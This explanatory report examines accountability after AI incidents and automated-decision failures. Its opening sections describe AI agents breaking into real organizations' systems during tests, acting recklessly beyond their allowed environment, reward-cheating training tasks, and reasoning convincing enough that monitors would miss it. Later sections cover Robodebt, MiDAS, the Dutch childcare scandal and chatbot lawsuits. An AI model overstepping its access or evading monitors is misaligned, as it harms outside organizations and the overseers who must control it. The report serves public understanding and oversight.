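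The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists 19 unauthorized actions that agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 AISI test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Someone outside the institute blocked the most serious attempt, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed the activity on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

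| Who ran the tests | Who noticed | Time before discovery | First public account | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own security team | Days | July 21 | Shut down the unreleased model involved; tightened its research network; paused some training |
| Anthropic | Its own staff, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months | July 30 | Paused some tests and training; added monitoring that can stop a run; set rules for outside testers |
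| AISI | Its own security team | Three days | August 4 | Requires a reason for internet access; adds live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |

No outside audit uncovered the break-ins at the two companies. The public learned of the first one from a victim with good logs and a skilled security team, and Anthropic began looking because a competitor had published. This supports the argument that disclosure by developers is useful, but the January incident might have stayed hidden if Hugging Face had kept worse records.

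### Were the repairs good enough?

Some of the changes delayed OpenAI's own work, which makes them more credible than a promise. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused one type of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of that type. The article also said a significant number of other research projects would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard.

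Anthropic had relied mainly on one defense, the setup of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the environment before each evaluation, tell the model explicitly what is off-limits, and monitor the run live.

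According to the same post, Anthropic's automated checks correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, which can teach a model to cheat, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The tasks stayed in use. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

A repair also has to address the right cause. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure. The test environment had an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open, and the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted considerable evidence that the systems they reached were real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

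Closing the connection would have been enough if the first explanation had been complete. Under the second explanation, the models themselves need to change, and that work is unfinished. When Anthropic recreated the most worrying incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behavior outside a simulation. It also found that one group of its new monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning was so convincing.

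Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI checking part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigation's conclusions beyond what the paper notes. The investigation covered events from June 26 to July 13, so it can help explain what went wrong but can't show whether later repairs worked. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its records and employees for an initial eight weeks.

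According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators conducting a full investigation should be able to run all the models involved, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. With that access, they could also recreate the original situation after a repair to check whether the behavior had stopped.

### What the authorities have done

Public authorities acted later, and so far they have mostly asked for information. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed to CBS News that on October 14 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).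 The marketing documents could be important because the commission could compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.

On October 26 the commission went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By then, Trump's Super Intelligence Force had announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and remedy them. That requirement is closer to an order to repair, but its effect depends on who checks the repairs and what happens to a company that makes none.

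The European Commission's AI Office also sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One question was whether the models had reached any organizations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

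The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have no power over the stage of development at which these models caused damage, and Parliament should close that gap.

None of these steps compensates the organizations whose systems the models entered. In its statement, OpenAI describes helping Hugging Face investigate and giving it access to a restricted program for security work, but doesn't mention payment. People who lose money because of a government computer system usually don't have the engineers, logs or lawyers that Hugging Face has.

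### Three failures at benefits agencies

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records, divided evenly across the year. It used no machine learning. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income. The scheme treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those for which she had truthfully reported nothing, and sent her a bill. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

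Michigan's unemployment agency also relied on fairly simple automation. Its MiDAS system, launched in October 2013, used fixed rules to look for mismatches between employers' and claimants' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread income evenly over weeks when people had not earned it. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and if they did not answer, it classified them as having committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest. The state later reviewed 22,427 decisions the system had made without human involvement and found that about 93 percent were wrong.

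Machine learning was only part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority scored new applications for risk with a model trained on past ones. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the officials who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high. The penalties came from a strict reading of the law, not from the model. Parents who had made a small mistake often had to repay a whole year's benefits, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also pursued some families without using the model, because they distrusted the families' childcare agency.

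| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Simple averaging | Machine learning to select cases, then decisions by officials | Fixed rules |
| People affected | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | More than 40,000 parents whom the government recognizes as victims | About 40,000 accused of fraud |
| Time until the practice stopped | Over four years (2015 to November 2019) | About six years for the model (2013 to 2019); longer for the harsh repayments | About two years (October 2013 to 2015) |
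| Who forced the change | Legal aid lawyers and a class action | Parents and their lawyers, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Claimants' lawyers and the courts |
| What the government paid or agreed to pay | About A$750 million in refunds; A$112 million in compensation; a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognized victim; billions of euros in total | About $21 million in refunds; a $20 million settlement |

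Robodebt was the simplest of these programs and harmed the most people. Anyone who read a description of it could understand what it did, so making the system more explainable would not have prevented the harm. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful, and in 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on it. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher authority, but the department did not appeal and kept sending bills to other people.

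The Dutch authorities also had early warnings. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of more than 200 families, and a tax authority official wrote a memo saying the authority had acted wrongly. The government resigned over the affair only in January 2021. Replacing the risk model in 2017 would have changed which parents officials checked, but those who made a small mistake would still have faced ruinous bills. Preventing those bills required a change in how the authorities applied the law, which the country's highest administrative court made in October 2019.

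Michigan stopped the automated decisions fastest but took much longer to pay compensation. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 on whether they had sued in time. In 2022 it ruled, by four votes to three, that people could claim money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to the $20 million settlement later that year, when some people had been waiting for nine years. If one judge had voted differently, the claimants might have received only refunds, even though the state had already admitted that most of the automated decisions were wrong.

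### Three American lawsuits

Claims against AI companies are at an earlier stage. In three of the best-known American cases, people say that an AI product seriously harmed them or their children.

| Case | Rulings | Settlement | Still to be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | The software company can be sued as the employers' agent; older applicants can join together | None announced | Whether the software discriminated |
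| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Product liability claims could go ahead | Agreed in January 2026; terms not public | Nothing between these parties |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | None on whether OpenAI is liable | None announced | Whether OpenAI is responsible for a teenager's death |

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and got none of them. He sued the company in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers, not their software supplier, make hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of the decision to its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. The group could be very large, as Workday had told the court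 that employers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. Settling is often the right choice for a family, which gets money sooner and avoids a trial. But these settlements mean no jury will decide whether the product was defective, and other families can't find out what the companies paid.

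In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam misused the product. The case is pending.

Both chatbot companies changed their products during the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed, but lawmakers and journalists were also pressing the companies, so it is hard to say how much. On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety, as Curi reported. Attorneys general can seek changes that apply to everyone, which a private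 settlement may not include.

### What made a remedy possible

People's ability to seek compensation depends heavily on who holds the records. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, so they had detailed evidence before they hired a lawyer. Rejected job applicants usually have only an email. They need a court to order the software company to hand over its data, and most of them don't know that software was involved. The age discrimination at iTutorGroup was discovered only because an applicant submitted the same application twice with different birth dates and got an interview when she appeared younger.

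Records also determine how quickly an agency can pay. Australian officials could refund most Robodebt payments without making people apply, because their databases showed who had paid and how the department had calculated each debt. Dutch parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The Dutch government later promised to compensate each family for its actual losses, including lost homes and jobs, and has spent years trying to establish what each family lost.

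An agency can often avoid a ruling by giving in to the few people who sue. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt bill in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, the department recalculated her debt as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. This did nothing for anyone else. A second legal aid client, Deanna Amato, obtained a court order in November 2019 in which the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A class action then made it much harder for the government to deal with people one at a time.

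A class action can settle for too little if the claimants don't know what officials knew. The first Robodebt settlement was reached before a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, had examined the scheme. The commission's 2023 report showed how officials had continued the scheme despite legal warnings. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath a few weeks before the government fell.

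Evaluators such as METR mostly lack this power. The Federal Trade Commission has it but works for the public as a whole and may never obtain anything for a particular victim. A better arrangement would let injured people use the evidence a regulator has collected, with trade secrets removed, so they don't each have to fight for the same logs.

Finally, someone has to be able to pay for both the remedy and the work of getting it. Governments paid in all three benefits cases, and a government can't go bankrupt as easily as a small software vendor. Legal aid paid for the early Robodebt cases, and a private law firm took on the class action. Individual claims would rarely have been worth the cost. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup on behalf of its rejected applicants and obtained $365,000 for more than 200 people. That is less than $2,000 each, which would not cover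 a lawyer's fees for an individual claim.

An agency that discovers its own mistake can avoid most of these costs. The benefits agency that wrongly refused Anna Novak and 211 others already has their names and the correct income limit. It could pay each of them the missing €900, a total of €190,800, without waiting for anyone to complain.
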